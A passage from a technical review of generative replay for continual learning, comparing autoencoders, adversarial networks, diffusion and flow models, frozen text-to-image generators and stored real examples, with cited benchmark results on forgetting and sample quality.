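Adversarial networks tend to produce sharp images but can suffer mode collapse, whereas variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images but are less likely to omit whole groups of images. If coverage matters more than sharpness, autoencoders should be better for replay. Dzemidovich and Gepperth (2022) mostly found this in *An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning*. They also tested the Wasserstein variant of the adversarial network, whose training loss is intended to make collapse less likely. The table gives accuracy on the first task after the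 solver had learned the second, averaged over ten runs.

| First task, then second | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Wasserstein variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, then 5 to 9 | 93.5% | 36.7% | 89.8% |
| 0 to 8, then 9 | 92.8% | 0% | 65.7% |
| 0, then 1 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 4, then 9 | 96.2% | 69.6% | 43.1% |
| 3, then 8 | 90.9% | 42.6% | 92.4% |

The adversarial network produced the old digits in very unequal numbers. The autoencoder's digits were more evenly balanced, and their blur did not appear to hurt the solver. The Wasserstein variant of the adversarial network took at least five times as long to train and sometimes still produced an unbalanced mix of digits.

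Missing digits can't explain the last three rows, where the first task had only one digit. A generator of 3s may have produced too few varieties of 3, or images too close to an 8. The table also compares generators with fixed settings, which Dzemidovich and Gepperth avoided tuning on the full dataset because a continual learner would not have the later tasks' data in advance.

Lesort and colleagues had found the opposite in their ten-task sequence. Classifiers trained on samples from an adversarial network reached 95.81% accuracy, while those trained on an autoencoder's samples reached 79.38%. When the generators learned all the digits together, the figures were 97.10% and 96.88%. The autoencoder could produce useful digits, but it lost much of that ability when trained repeatedly on its own output, perhaps because each new autoencoder blurs images that the previous one had already blurred.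 With only two tasks, as in the table, the replayed images come from a generator trained only on real images.

The test may also have favoured sharp images, because a new classifier had to learn from them. The Wasserstein variant is not consistently better. In their comparison of conditional and unconditional replay, Lesort and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial networks were more stable than a Wasserstein version and prevented forgetting better. No type of generator is best in every setting. Mode collapse is the main danger for adversarial networks, even over two tasks, while the blur of autoencoders becomes more serious as the number of tasks grows.

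### Rare cases

A generator can have high recall and still miss the data that matters most for a task. Suppose one surveillance clip in a hundred shows an accident or a theft. A generator that produces only normal clips can have a recall of 0.99, but replay from it gives a detector no examples of the accidents and thefts it must detect.

*CADE* (Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in detectors that learn one camera scene after another. Normal footage greatly outnumbers anomalies, and the labels state only whether a whole video contains an anomaly, so most of an "anomalous" video may be normal. The imbalance and the vague labels can each push a generator towards normal samples. The researchers therefore trained one generator for normal videos and another for anomalous ones. These generate the kind of features that a frozen video network extracts, rather than video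 frames.

The metric is the probability that a detector scores an anomalous frame above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. On ShanghaiTech, a set of videos from 13 scenes, one detector reached 0.564 after plain sequential training, 0.849 with the full method and 0.852 with joint training. The full method also combined the scores of three detectors. The paired generators alone gave 0.798, compared with 0.693 for replay from ordinary autoencoders.

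That comparison does not prove that a separate generator for anomalies was the reason, because the ordinary version also used two autoencoders. The new generators differed in having private and shared parts for the two kinds of video and an adversarial loss. Hashimoto and colleagues also do not report how many anomalies each generator produced. On a second set of videos, replay from ordinary autoencoders scored 0.536, below the 0.677 for plain sequential training, so poor replay could be worse than no replay, as on CIFAR-100.

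### How far have better image generators moved the limit?

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) reports that replaying images from a pretrained text-to-image model, on its own, works noticeably less well than replaying real images. Modern versions of these models can produce convincing photographs of most everyday objects. A trainer can also use one without further training, which avoids the errors that Palma and colleagues measured in generators trained task after task.

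The researchers used Qwen-Image, a recent text-to-image model, to replay CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. A second model described the real images of each class, including their colour, pose and background, and these descriptions served as prompts. Class-incremental accuracy, averaged over all stages, was only 33.27%, compared with 24.72% for plain sequential training and 30.69% for Learning without Forgetting.

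The solver still separated classes within a task, but it mostly erred by assigning real photographs of old classes to the newest task. In training, all the old examples were synthetic and only the new classes had real photographs, so any trace of the generator's style identified an old class. Test photographs are all real and lack that trace, so the solver classified them as new. The researchers call this a domain shortcut, and their analysis predicts it when the difference between real and synthetic images is large compared with the differences between classes. Digits differ strongly in shape, which may be why blurry ones did so little harm.

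To remove the shortcut, the researchers also generated images of the new classes, for which they had real photographs. Comparing real and synthetic features of the same class reveals the generator's style. They then corrected the features of all the images, old and new:

| Correction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.27% |
| Subtract the average difference between real and synthetic features | 41.02% |
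| Shrink the main directions in which they differ | 58.46% |
| Both | 67.69% |
| Full method, with a loss that pulls synthetic features towards real ones | 69.73% |
| Joint training on real images | 70.45% |

Removing the main directions, instead of shrinking them by 80%, lowered the full method's accuracy to 56.92%, so those directions also carry information about the classes.

A better generator made little difference. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model, accuracy was 32.65% without correction and 68.84% with it. Both generators evidently covered the old classes well enough for a solver to come close to joint training. Without correction, the solver was held back because the images of old classes differed consistently in style from those of new classes. Using one generator for half of the old classes and the other for the rest raised uncorrected accuracy to about 39%, probably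 because the synthetic images no longer shared a single style.

These averages include the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse, so they can't be compared directly with the final result of 0.344 from 2020. They also depend on a generator trained on a vast outside collection, which very likely included the everyday objects in CIFAR-100. Specialised classes may be harder. *Beyond Synthetic Replays* (2025) reports that simple prompts such as "A photo of" plus a class name miss fine details and preserve old classes poorly. The researchers instead learned a prompt for each class from a few of its real images. *DiffClass* (2024) found that a gap between real and synthetic images remained even after training meant to match their distributions. To address this, the researchers trained the solver on both kinds of image in every task, labelled by origin as well as class.

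## How is the generator kept from forgetting?

The generator is a neural network that learns one task after another, so it can forget too. One objection to generative replay is that it only moves the forgetting from the solver to the generator. For example, when the fifth pair of digits arrives, the only source of 0s and 1s is a generator that has relearned them three times from its own earlier images.

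### How small losses add up

If each retraining loses 5% of the remaining coverage of the first task, the share left after $n$ retrainings is $0.95^n$. That is 81% after four, 60% after ten and less than 1% after 99. Keeping 90% after ten retrainings would require each one to lose no more than about 1%.

This calculation assumes that every retraining loses the same fraction, independently of what the earlier ones lost. If every generator fails on the same few difficult shapes, coverage drops once and then stays constant. If poor samples make the next generator worse, the losses accelerate. The rapid decline after about 15 of the 100 permuted MNIST tasks looks more like acceleration, although the generator also had to produce more kinds of image with each task.

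Average coverage across tasks can hide how much the generator has forgotten of the earliest ones. If it loses 5% of its remaining coverage of each earlier task whenever it learns a new one, then after 11 tasks the average is still 78%, but coverage of the first task is down to 60%.

### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the decay of generative models trained on the output of earlier models. Rare cases usually disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety. This can happen even with a bell curve. If you draw 20 numbers from one, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process from the new curve, each fitted curve has on average 95% of the variance of the one before, so about 60% is left after ten rounds.

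Mixing in original data limits the decline in variance. If each number has a one in ten chance of coming from the original curve, the average variance never falls below 65% of its starting value. Generative replay no longer has the real data for the old tasks, so the generated samples replace those data instead of supplementing them.

Each round adds real data, but only from other tasks. Photographs of 8s can't restore a lost style of 1, though they may help with strokes that both digits share. Generative replay has an advantage over the bell curve example because the trainer can draw fresh samples at every step. This nearly eliminates the small-sample error that causes the whole decline in that example. Another advantage is that the new generator usually starts from the old one's weights. The main danger is therefore a systematic error such as blur, which more samples won't remove.

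### When a generator's own output makes the task impossible

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, analyse this kind of feedback as a game in which a "language" is an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known class. Each round, the opponent shows the generator a string from that language, and the generator answers with its own. The generator wins if, from some round on, every answer is a string in the language that the opponent has not yet shown. In the version with replay, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier answers, including ones outside the language, without marking them as the generator's.

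Whether replay makes winning harder depends on the class of languages and on how strong a guarantee the generator must give:

| Required guarantee | Finite class | Countable class | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win after a fixed number of distinct examples, the same for every language | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The same, but the number may depend on the language | No effect | Can become impossible | Can become impossible |
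| Win eventually, if the stream shows the whole language in the end | No effect | No effect | Can become impossible |
| Eventually name a whole language that lies inside the true one | Can become impossible | Can become impossible | Can become impossible |

The first guarantee still holds because the generator can repeat the first example until it has seen enough distinct examples. Everything it has output by then is valid, so replay can't mislead it.

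The second guarantee fails for a simple class. One language consists of all positive integers. Each of the others, one for every $n$, consists of the numbers 1 to $n$ plus zero and all negative integers. Suppose the generator is guaranteed to succeed on the positive integers after $d$ examples. The opponent shows 1 to $d$ and then only repeats the generator's answers. To meet the guarantee, the generator must keep producing new positive integers. But the same stream is also possible when the true language is the one with $n = d$, where every positive integer above $d$ is invalid. The generator can't meet the guarantee for both languages, because it soon runs out of numbers from 1 to $d$.

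These results bear on continual learning only indirectly. The generator in the game keeps the entire stream, whereas a replay trainer has lost the old data. But the trainer can tell which samples are artificial, and the impossibility proofs depend on hiding this from the generator. Winning also requires only valid new strings, so a generator could win while forever producing strings from one narrow part of the language. Even where replay does not affect the game, winning therefore does not guarantee coverage.

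### Why plain replay blurs a diffusion model

Diffusion models make the build-up of errors easy to see. In training, a clean image $x_0$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$ to give

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets the amount of noise at step $t$. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise by minimising $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. Plain generative replay uses the same loss, with an image from the old model as $x_0$.

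Generating that image in full can take 1,000 denoising steps, so trainers often use DDIM, a sampler that needs far fewer. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023) used two steps for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ten for CIFAR-10. The resulting images are recognisable but smooth. A network trained on them learns to remove fine detail as if it were noise, so its own samples are even smoother, and the next model is trained on those. After five tasks, the outline of a T-shirt was still visible, but most of its detail had gone.

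An "image" with a single pixel shows the mechanism. Let the real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noisy input be $x_t = (x_0 + \varepsilon)/\sqrt2$. If the clean values have variance $v$, the best prediction of the noise is

$$\frac{\sqrt2}{1+v}\,x_t$$

For the real data this is $0.71\,x_t$. If the shortcut sampler loses a fifth of the variance, the replayed values have $v = 0.8$, and the new model learns $0.79\,x_t$ instead, so it removes too much. If the sampler loses a fifth of the remaining variance in every round, only 41% is left after four rounds.

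### Copying the old model's predictions

Masip and colleagues kept the generated images as inputs but changed the target. In generative distillation, the trainer adds noise to a generated image, runs the result through the frozen old model, and trains the new model to make the same noise prediction:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

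The noise level varies at random, so the new model learns to copy the old one's predictions throughout the denoising chain, not only its finished images. In the single-pixel example, the old model predicts $0.71\,x_t$ for every input. A linear model that copies it learns exactly that coefficient, even if the replayed values have too little variance. Blurry inputs do less harm because the targets still come from a network that has learned the missing detail.

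Masip and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks of two classes each. The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using an image classifier's features. Class mismatch, the KL divergence between the real and generated class proportions, measures whether the generator still produces every class. Lower is better for both.

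| Method | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Class mismatch | CIFAR-10: FID | Class mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 68.8 | 4.82 | 55.8 | 1.14 |
| Plain generative replay | 211.8 | 3.39 | 96.4 | 0.74 |
| Distillation on the new task's images | 65.0 | 0.37 | 62.1 | 0.49 |
| Distillation on pure noise | 38.9 | 0.85 | 51.4 | 0.75 |
| Generative distillation | 23.5 | 0.25 | 42.3 | 0.15 |
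| Joint training | 15.5 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.12 |

Plain replay had a worse FID than no replay. Distillation on pure noise had a much better FID than plain replay, so even inputs that look nothing like clothing can preserve much of the ability to denoise. But the models distilled on noise produced too many images of the newest classes. Keeping the classes in balance required inputs closer to the old data.

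Better sampling did not make up for plain replay's worse training targets. Using 100 sampling steps instead of two improved its FID on Fashion-MNIST to 57.5, still far worse than distillation with two steps. Distillation also gained from more steps on CIFAR-10, where its FID with 100 steps was 30.5, about the same as joint training.

Distillation requires one more pass through the old model than plain replay does. A training step took 1.13 times as long as with plain replay on Fashion-MNIST and 1.06 times as long on CIFAR-10, with no increase in memory. Both methods are much slower than training without replay, taking about five times as long per step on CIFAR-10. Masip and colleagues chose the weight on the distillation loss by running the whole Fashion-MNIST sequence several times, which a real continual learner can't do.

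A good generator score did not guarantee an accurate classifier. When a classifier learned the same tasks with replay from these generators, distillation raised its final accuracy from 50% to 72% on Fashion-MNIST and from 26% to 31% on CIFAR-10. Joint training reached 92% and 77%. The CIFAR-10 generator produced the ten classes in nearly the right proportions, so most of the shortfall on that dataset must come from how the images looked within each class, or from the labels.

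### Adding a penalty on weight changes

Distillation slows the build-up of errors but does not stop it. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested it on a longer sequence, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet split into 20 tasks and the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. With distillation alone, the average FID levelled off and then began to climb again at around the tenth task, so a run of five tasks would have missed the rise. Images of early classes became noisy and hard to recognise.

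Their remedy combined distillation with a new form of elastic weight consolidation. Elastic weight consolidation needs the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the old task depends on each weight and each pair of weights. The full matrix is far too big to store for a large network, so the usual version keeps only the diagonal, which treats every weight separately.

Diffusion models allow a better shortcut. When an image is almost entirely noise, the best guess at the noise is close to a scaled copy of the input, whatever the image. Different training examples then push the weights in nearly the same direction, $\mu$, and the Fisher matrix is approximately a multiple of $\mu\mu^\top$, a matrix of rank 1. The penalty becomes

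$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k c_k\,\big(\mu_k\cdot(\theta-\theta_k^*)\big)^2$$

where $\theta_k^*$ are the weights after task $k$ and $c_k$ is a single number that sets the scale.

Consider an example with two weights and $\mu = (1,1)$, ignoring constants. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has no effect on the old task, and the rank-1 penalty is 0. Raising both by 1 gives a rank-1 penalty of 4. A diagonal penalty is 2 in both cases, so it discourages a harmless change and penalizes a harmful one too little.

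In a small MNIST model, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix was about 45 times the second largest at one fairly high noise level. It was less dominant at the lowest noise level tested, where the ratio was known only to exceed 2.5. The approximation is therefore least accurate at low noise, when denoising fills in fine detail.

The table shows the final FID averaged over the tasks and, in brackets, the average rise since each task was learned. The first three datasets had five tasks each. These averages are not comparable with the earlier scores, which pooled all classes.

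| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 penalty alone | 65.2 (58.3) | 96.9 (82.1) | 120.0 (77.4) | 74.3 (41.3) |
| Distillation alone | 10.1 (2.3) | 19.1 (3.9) | 61.2 (16.6) | 69.0 (46.2) |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 14.3 (5.2) | 27.7 (9.1) | 72.6 (17.9) | 73.8 (25.8) |
| Distillation and rank-1 penalty | 7.6 (0.6) | 15.4 (0.9) | 50.5 (7.4) | 48.5 (15.2) |
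| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

The penalty works only with replay. Wang and colleagues suggest that without replay, training on different tasks leads to weights too far apart for any one set to suit all the tasks. On ImageNet, the combination cut forgetting by two thirds and quality declined gradually, but the final FID was still four times that of joint training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average FID improved as new tasks arrived, so real data from one task can sometimes help the generator with another.

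This comparison did not include plain replay. Compared with plain replay, the combined method adds distillation's extra pass and one quick vector product per past task. It also stores a model-sized vector for each past task, or 19 vectors by the last of 20 tasks.

*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (Wang, Gupta and MacLellan, 2026) tests the same combination on two sequences of ten tasks. It describes the penalty as a trust region, a zone around the old weights within which the old tasks should still work. On 500 ImageNet classes, average FID was 44.5, compared with 53.4 for distillation alone. In the other sequence, a diffusion model generated a robot's movements for skills such as closing a window. The success rate was 88.3%, compared with 85.3% for distillation and 17.9% for plain sequential training. The combination needs more resources than plain replay for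 the same reasons as before.

The penalty also made performance on the first task easier to recover. After each change of task on ImageNet, the researchers counted the training steps until the FID on the first task was back within 30% of its original value. With the penalty, this never took more than 55 steps. With distillation alone, it took at most five steps after the first three changes, but after later changes the model never recovered to that level. Neither method recovered to within 10% after the third change.

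Their theory relates this to meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to a task. Near the old weights, the gradient of the combined loss on an old task points in the same direction as the gradient of a standard meta-learning method. But under the same approximations, the gradient of replay alone does too. So the theory can't explain why adding the penalty speeds up recovery, and the evidence for that is experimental.

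### Replaying unfinished images

Distillation still generates a complete image only to cover it with noise again. Trajectory replay, from Palma and colleagues, skips that detour. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network gives a velocity at every point on a path from noise, at time 0, to an image, at time 1. For the old tasks, the trainer picks a random time $t$, follows the frozen model's path from noise only as far as $t$, and trains the new model to match the old velocity there. For the new task, it uses the ordinary loss on real images $x_1$ and noise $x_0$:

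$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t)-b_{\text{old}}(x_t)\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2, \qquad x = t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0$$

Here $v$ is the updated generator's velocity, $b_{\text{old}}$ is the old generator's, and $\lambda$ is the share of replay. Palma and colleagues prove that the best $v$ at each point is an average of the velocities for the old and new data, weighted by how densely each set of paths passes through that point. For example, if $\lambda$ is one half and a point has three times as many old paths as new ones, with velocities of 2 for the old data and −2 for the new, then $v = (3\times2-2)/4 = 1$. Starting from noise and following $v$ produces old and new images in exactly the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

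The replayed inputs are now points on the old model's own paths, where the new model will need the right velocity to produce old images. An error in following a path changes only the point at which the old model's velocity is computed. The training target is still the old model's exact velocity at that point, whereas plain replay would treat the faulty image as real data.

A random stopping time is on average halfway along the path, so if a full image takes 20 network evaluations, trajectory replay needs about ten, plus one for the target. The whole training run was 1.22 to 1.65 times cheaper than with plain replay. The FID results cover five tasks on each of the first two datasets and three on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset:

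| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Plain replay, equal task weights | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Plain replay, tuned weights | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Trajectory replay, equal task weights | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory replay, tuned weights | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |
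| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |

On CIFAR-10, trajectory replay clearly beat distillation only with tuned weights, and the tuning used real images from old tasks. Its advantage on ImageNet-100 did not depend on tuning. The distillation row comes from diffusion models and the other replay rows come from flow models, so the training target is not the only difference between them.

A harsher test of sampling errors replaced the slow sampler with a learned shortcut that jumps from noise to any later time in one step. With equal task weights on CIFAR-10, plain replay's FID got much worse, reaching 180.2, while trajectory replay's was 36.8, slightly better than with the slow sampler. This is good evidence that crude sampling does little harm when the targets are correct.

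Palma and colleagues also trained a generator on microscope images of cells from three experiments, one after another. The final FID was 17.2 with trajectory replay and 22.2 with plain replay. Most of the difference came from the oldest experiment, where the scores were about 40 and 71, as expected if errors build up with each retraining. Generative distillation did worse here than training without replay, so its success on everyday images does not carry over to every kind of data.

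Trajectory replay does not protect against errors in the old model. Each new model copies those errors, and Palma and colleagues acknowledge that they may compound over long sequences of tasks. The longest sequence they tested had five tasks, half the length at which distillation began to fail on ImageNet.

### Using a frozen generator

A trainer can avoid the build-up altogether by using a pretrained generator without updating it. Its coverage of an old task may be incomplete, but it stays the same. A frozen generator that covers 80% of the first task is at first worse than one that starts with full coverage and loses 5% with each retraining, but it is better from the fifth retraining on.

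The approach assumes that the pretraining data included inputs like those of the old task, and that the trainer can request them by class name or written description and knows how often each kind occurred. These assumptions are reasonable for the everyday objects in CIFAR-100, where replay from off-the-shelf text-to-image models came close to joint training after a correction for style. They are doubtful for the microscope images, because a general image model was probably trained on few images of cells with one laboratory's staining, and that staining would be very hard to specify in a prompt.

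Fine-tuning the generator on such data brings the forgetting back, however much it learned beforehand. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) taught Stable Diffusion five new subjects in turn, starting with a particular dog. Without replay, requests for the dog increasingly produced whichever subject the model had learned last. The paper's remedy was to store compressed versions of the real images.

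Another option is to keep the shared generator frozen and train a small set of extra weights for each task while its real data are available, as Shen and colleagues did for faked faces. Later tasks then can't overwrite earlier ones, and no generator has to learn from its own samples. However, storage grows with every task, and the generator can still fail to reproduce part of the data the extra weights were trained on.

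## Are generated samples better than stored examples?

Real examples stored in a buffer don't change as the model learns new tasks, so they avoid the gradual losses of a generator retrained on its own output. But a buffer is usually small. A generator can supply any number of samples, though they all come from an imperfect model of the old data.

### What a small sample leaves out

Suppose one in a hundred people writes the digit 1 with a horizontal base. The probability that 100 randomly chosen 1s include none of this kind is

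$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The chance that a random buffer misses a subtype making up 1% of a class is about 5% with 300 stored examples of that class and below 1% with 500. If a class had 100 equally common subtypes, a random buffer of 100 examples would contain about 63 of them on average. The network may still remember a missing subtype, since replaying plain 1s also gives some protection to 1s written with a base.

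When a buffer contains any 1s with a base, it often contains only one. In the split-digit experiment, training on the second task replays about 64 images of each old digit at each of 2,000 steps, or about 128,000 images of 1s. Training would repeat that single stored image about 1,280 times. A generator that draws 1s with a base a tenth as often as it should would produce about 128 of them, probably all slightly different. A generator that has dropped the subtype would produce none, however long training lasts.

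The average loss on old data shows the same trade-off. For a fixed network, $m$ random stored examples estimate this average with a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between old inputs. A generator can make the sampling error negligible, but it leaves a bias $b$ that more samples don't reduce. The buffer gives the better estimate once

$$m > \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

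With $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, that takes 100 examples. Halving the generator's bias raises the number to 400. In practice the buffer needs to be larger, because training on the stored examples lowers the loss on them more than on other old inputs.

A trainer can also choose which examples to store. If they know that 1s with a base matter, they can store ten of them while the real data are still available, which is easier than making a generator produce them reliably.

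### Digits and photographs give opposite answers

van de Ven and colleagues tested both kinds of memory in their 2022 comparison, with 100 stored images per class for the methods that used a buffer. The table gives class-incremental accuracy after the last task.

| Method | What it keeps | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | Nothing | 19.89% | 7.71% |
| Standard generative replay | Generator of images | 90.35% | 9.67% |
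| Brain-inspired replay | Generator of images (MNIST) or features (CIFAR-100) | 94.41% | 25.81% |
| Experience replay | 100 images per class | 88.79% | 37.57% |
| iCaRL | 100 images per class | 92.49% | 37.83% |
| Generative classifier | One generator per class | 93.82% | 46.83% |
| Joint training | All real data | 98.17% | 49.78% |

Both forms of generative replay outperformed experience replay on digits but did worse on photographs. The bias argument would lead us to expect this, because digits are much easier to imitate.

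The buffers also differed greatly in relative size. A hundred images are less than 2% of the training data for an MNIST digit but 20% of the 500 training images for a CIFAR-100 class. At the MNIST proportion, the buffer would have held about eight images per CIFAR-100 class. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that directly comparing generated samples with stored examples can be arbitrary, because the result depends heavily on the number of stored examples and the type of generator. Their early tests also suggested that a smaller weight on the replay loss would have helped several replay methods on CIFAR-100 but worsened results on MNIST.

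The ranking on photographs also changes with the setting. When the network received a task label with each CIFAR-100 image, brain-inspired replay scored 79.14% and experience replay 76.43%. When it received no label and did not have to identify the task, experience replay was ahead again, with 39.00% against 30.26%.

How a method uses its buffer can matter as much as what the buffer contains. A-GEM stores as many real images as ordinary experience replay, but uses them only to block weight changes that would raise the loss on them. It reached 20.38% on class-incremental CIFAR-100, little more than half the score of experience replay. iCaRL trains on its stored images, then averages their features by class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. It clearly beat experience replay only when the buffer was fairly small.

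### Why a network can fit its buffer and still forget

A network soon learns a small buffer perfectly. *Rehearsal revealed* compares the loss on the buffer with the loss on test images from the old task as the weights move from one task to the next. Training starts from weights that suit the old task and ends near the edge of the region where the buffer loss is low. With only a few stored examples, this edge doesn't match the edge of the low-loss region for the whole old task, so weights with almost no loss on the buffer can already have a high loss on other old images.

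The researchers trained on the buffer alone for up to 20 extra steps after each task to move the weights back from the edge. They made ten passes through each task's data to encourage overfitting, so fewer passes might do less harm. The table shows average accuracy over five tasks.

| Images stored in total | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, extra steps | 82.3% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
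| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10, extra steps | 47.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 25 classes | 25.7% | 39.7% | 46.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, extra steps | 29.8% | 42.3% | 47.4% |

Accuracy rose even though the extra steps gave the network more practice on images it had already memorised, so memorisation alone can't explain the harm. The position of the weights near a badly estimated edge also matters, and a larger buffer gives a better estimate of that edge.

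On MNIST, storing 1,000 images (100 per digit) gave 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.35% for standard generative replay in the 2022 comparison. The two experiments trained their networks differently, but a simple generator of digits seems to work about as well as 100 stored images per digit. It works far better than ten per digit, which gave 72.9%.

If every training step uses fresh samples from the generator, the network can't memorise them one by one. This may partly explain why many pseudo-samples worked better than a few fixed real items in Robins's small network. However, a biased generator can still cause the network to learn a boundary in the wrong place.

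### Classifying with generators instead of replaying their samples

The generative classifier came close to joint training on CIFAR-100 without replaying anything. van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, trained a separate variational autoencoder on each class. To classify an image $x$, they estimated how probable it was under each class's model and chose

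$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$, which they took to be equal for all classes. Learning a new class does not change the models of the old ones, so they can't be forgotten. The method also avoids task confusion, because the models for 1s and 2s can be compared on every test image.

The researchers then used the same generators for replay. They trained an ordinary classifier only on generated samples and mixed all the classes, so no sequence of tasks could cause forgetting. CORe50 contains video frames of moving objects in ten classes.

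| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators used directly to classify | 93.79% | 56.03% | 49.55% | 70.81% |
| Classifier trained on their samples | 85.93% | 13.71% | 33.84% | 47.86% |
| Joint training on real images | 98.23% | 82.07% | 54.08% | 71.85% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on samples barely beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The generators could classify more than half of the images correctly, but their samples looked poor. A blurry model of cats may still fit a cat photograph better than a blurry model of lorries does, but a classifier trained only on blurry cats may not recognise a sharp one. Much of the generator's information about the old classes can be lost when the trainer turns it into samples and trains another network on them, so the failure of generative replay on photographs does not prove that the generator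 kept too little information.

Classification is much slower with this method. The autoencoder can't calculate $p(x\mid y)$ exactly, so the researchers estimated it from random draws $z_s$ of the encoder's compressed description:

$$p(x\mid y) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_y(x\mid z_s)\,p(z_s)}{q_y(z_s\mid x)}$$

Here $p_y(x\mid z)$ comes from the decoder for class $y$, $q_y(z\mid x)$ comes from its encoder, and $p(z)$ is the standard normal distribution. The main results used 10,000 draws per class, or a million decoder passes for one CIFAR-100 image. Accuracy was still 48.45% with ten draws per class and 45.02% with one. Even one draw per class takes 100 encoder passes and 100 decoder passes per image, whereas a network trained with replay needs a single pass.

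The high scores on CIFAR-100 and CORe50 also depended on frozen, pretrained layers, so the autoencoders only had to model features. On CIFAR-10, where they had to model raw pixels, the score was 26 points below that of joint training.

### Real episodes overtake generated ones

In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real and generated replay for a robot. Their model predicts the video the robot's cameras will record and the actions the robot should take, so it can generate a whole episode of a learned task from a written instruction. They trained it on four LIBERO sequences of ten manipulation tasks each, replaying 20 episodes for every earlier task.

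| Replay | Average success after the last task |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Generated episodes, unedited | 70.4% |
| Generated episodes, shortened and filtered | 92.7% |
| Real episodes | 94.6% |

In the unedited episodes, the robot kept moving aimlessly after finishing a task, and the generated actions drifted away from the generated video. Fang and colleagues used a vision-language model to find the point where each task was complete and cut the episode there. They then simulated the actions and kept the 20 of 40 episodes in which the robot's motion best matched the video. Unfiltered samples would have been much less useful. In a separate check of 400 generated episodes, the actions completed the task in 82.5% of the fifth that best matched the video, and in 41.2% of the fifth that matched it worst.

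A gap remained on the longest tasks, where real episodes gave 94.1% and filtered ones 88.9%. In one plotted task, the generated movements followed the real ones at first but deviated more as the episode went on.

They also varied the number of replayed episodes in one LIBERO sequence. With a single episode per earlier task, filtered generated replay reached 79.2% and real replay 69.6%. As episodes were added, real replay soon overtook generated replay and stayed slightly ahead, and neither improved much beyond 20 episodes. Fang and colleagues suggest that a generated episode shows the model's typical behaviour for a task, whereas a single real demonstration may be unusual. More real demonstrations would then add coverage, while more generated ones would mostly repeat the same behaviour and its errors.

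The crossing fits the idea that sampling error shrinks as a buffer grows while a generator's bias remains. The exact size of the early advantage is uncertain because the error bars cover repeated trials of the robot, not repeated training runs, and because the single generated episode was the better of two candidates.

Fang and colleagues generated each task's episodes just after the model had learned the task, then stored them. The model therefore never had to reproduce a task after learning several others, which avoids much of the problem of forgetting in the generator. However, the method saves no storage, because generated episodes take up about as much space as real ones. It is most useful when someone receives a trained robot model without its training data.

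Real examples also worked well when the network being trained was itself a generator. In the microscope experiment by Palma and colleagues, replaying stored real images matched or slightly beat joint training on every reported score.

### Are generated faces more varied than stored ones?

In face-forgery detection, Shen and colleagues argue that generated samples are better because they are more varied. They compared 500 stored images with 500 generated ones, and the generated set scored higher on all three diversity measures. For example, the perceptual distance between images was 0.560 in the generated set and 0.516 in the stored set.

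Greater diversity does not prove better coverage. If the stored images are a random sample, the average distance between them should be about the same as in the full dataset, whether the sample holds 500 images or 50,000. A generated set with a larger average distance would vary more than the real data, perhaps because some of its images fall outside the old distribution. If the stored images were chosen by a rule that favoured similar ones, a better rule might make them as diverse as the generated set.

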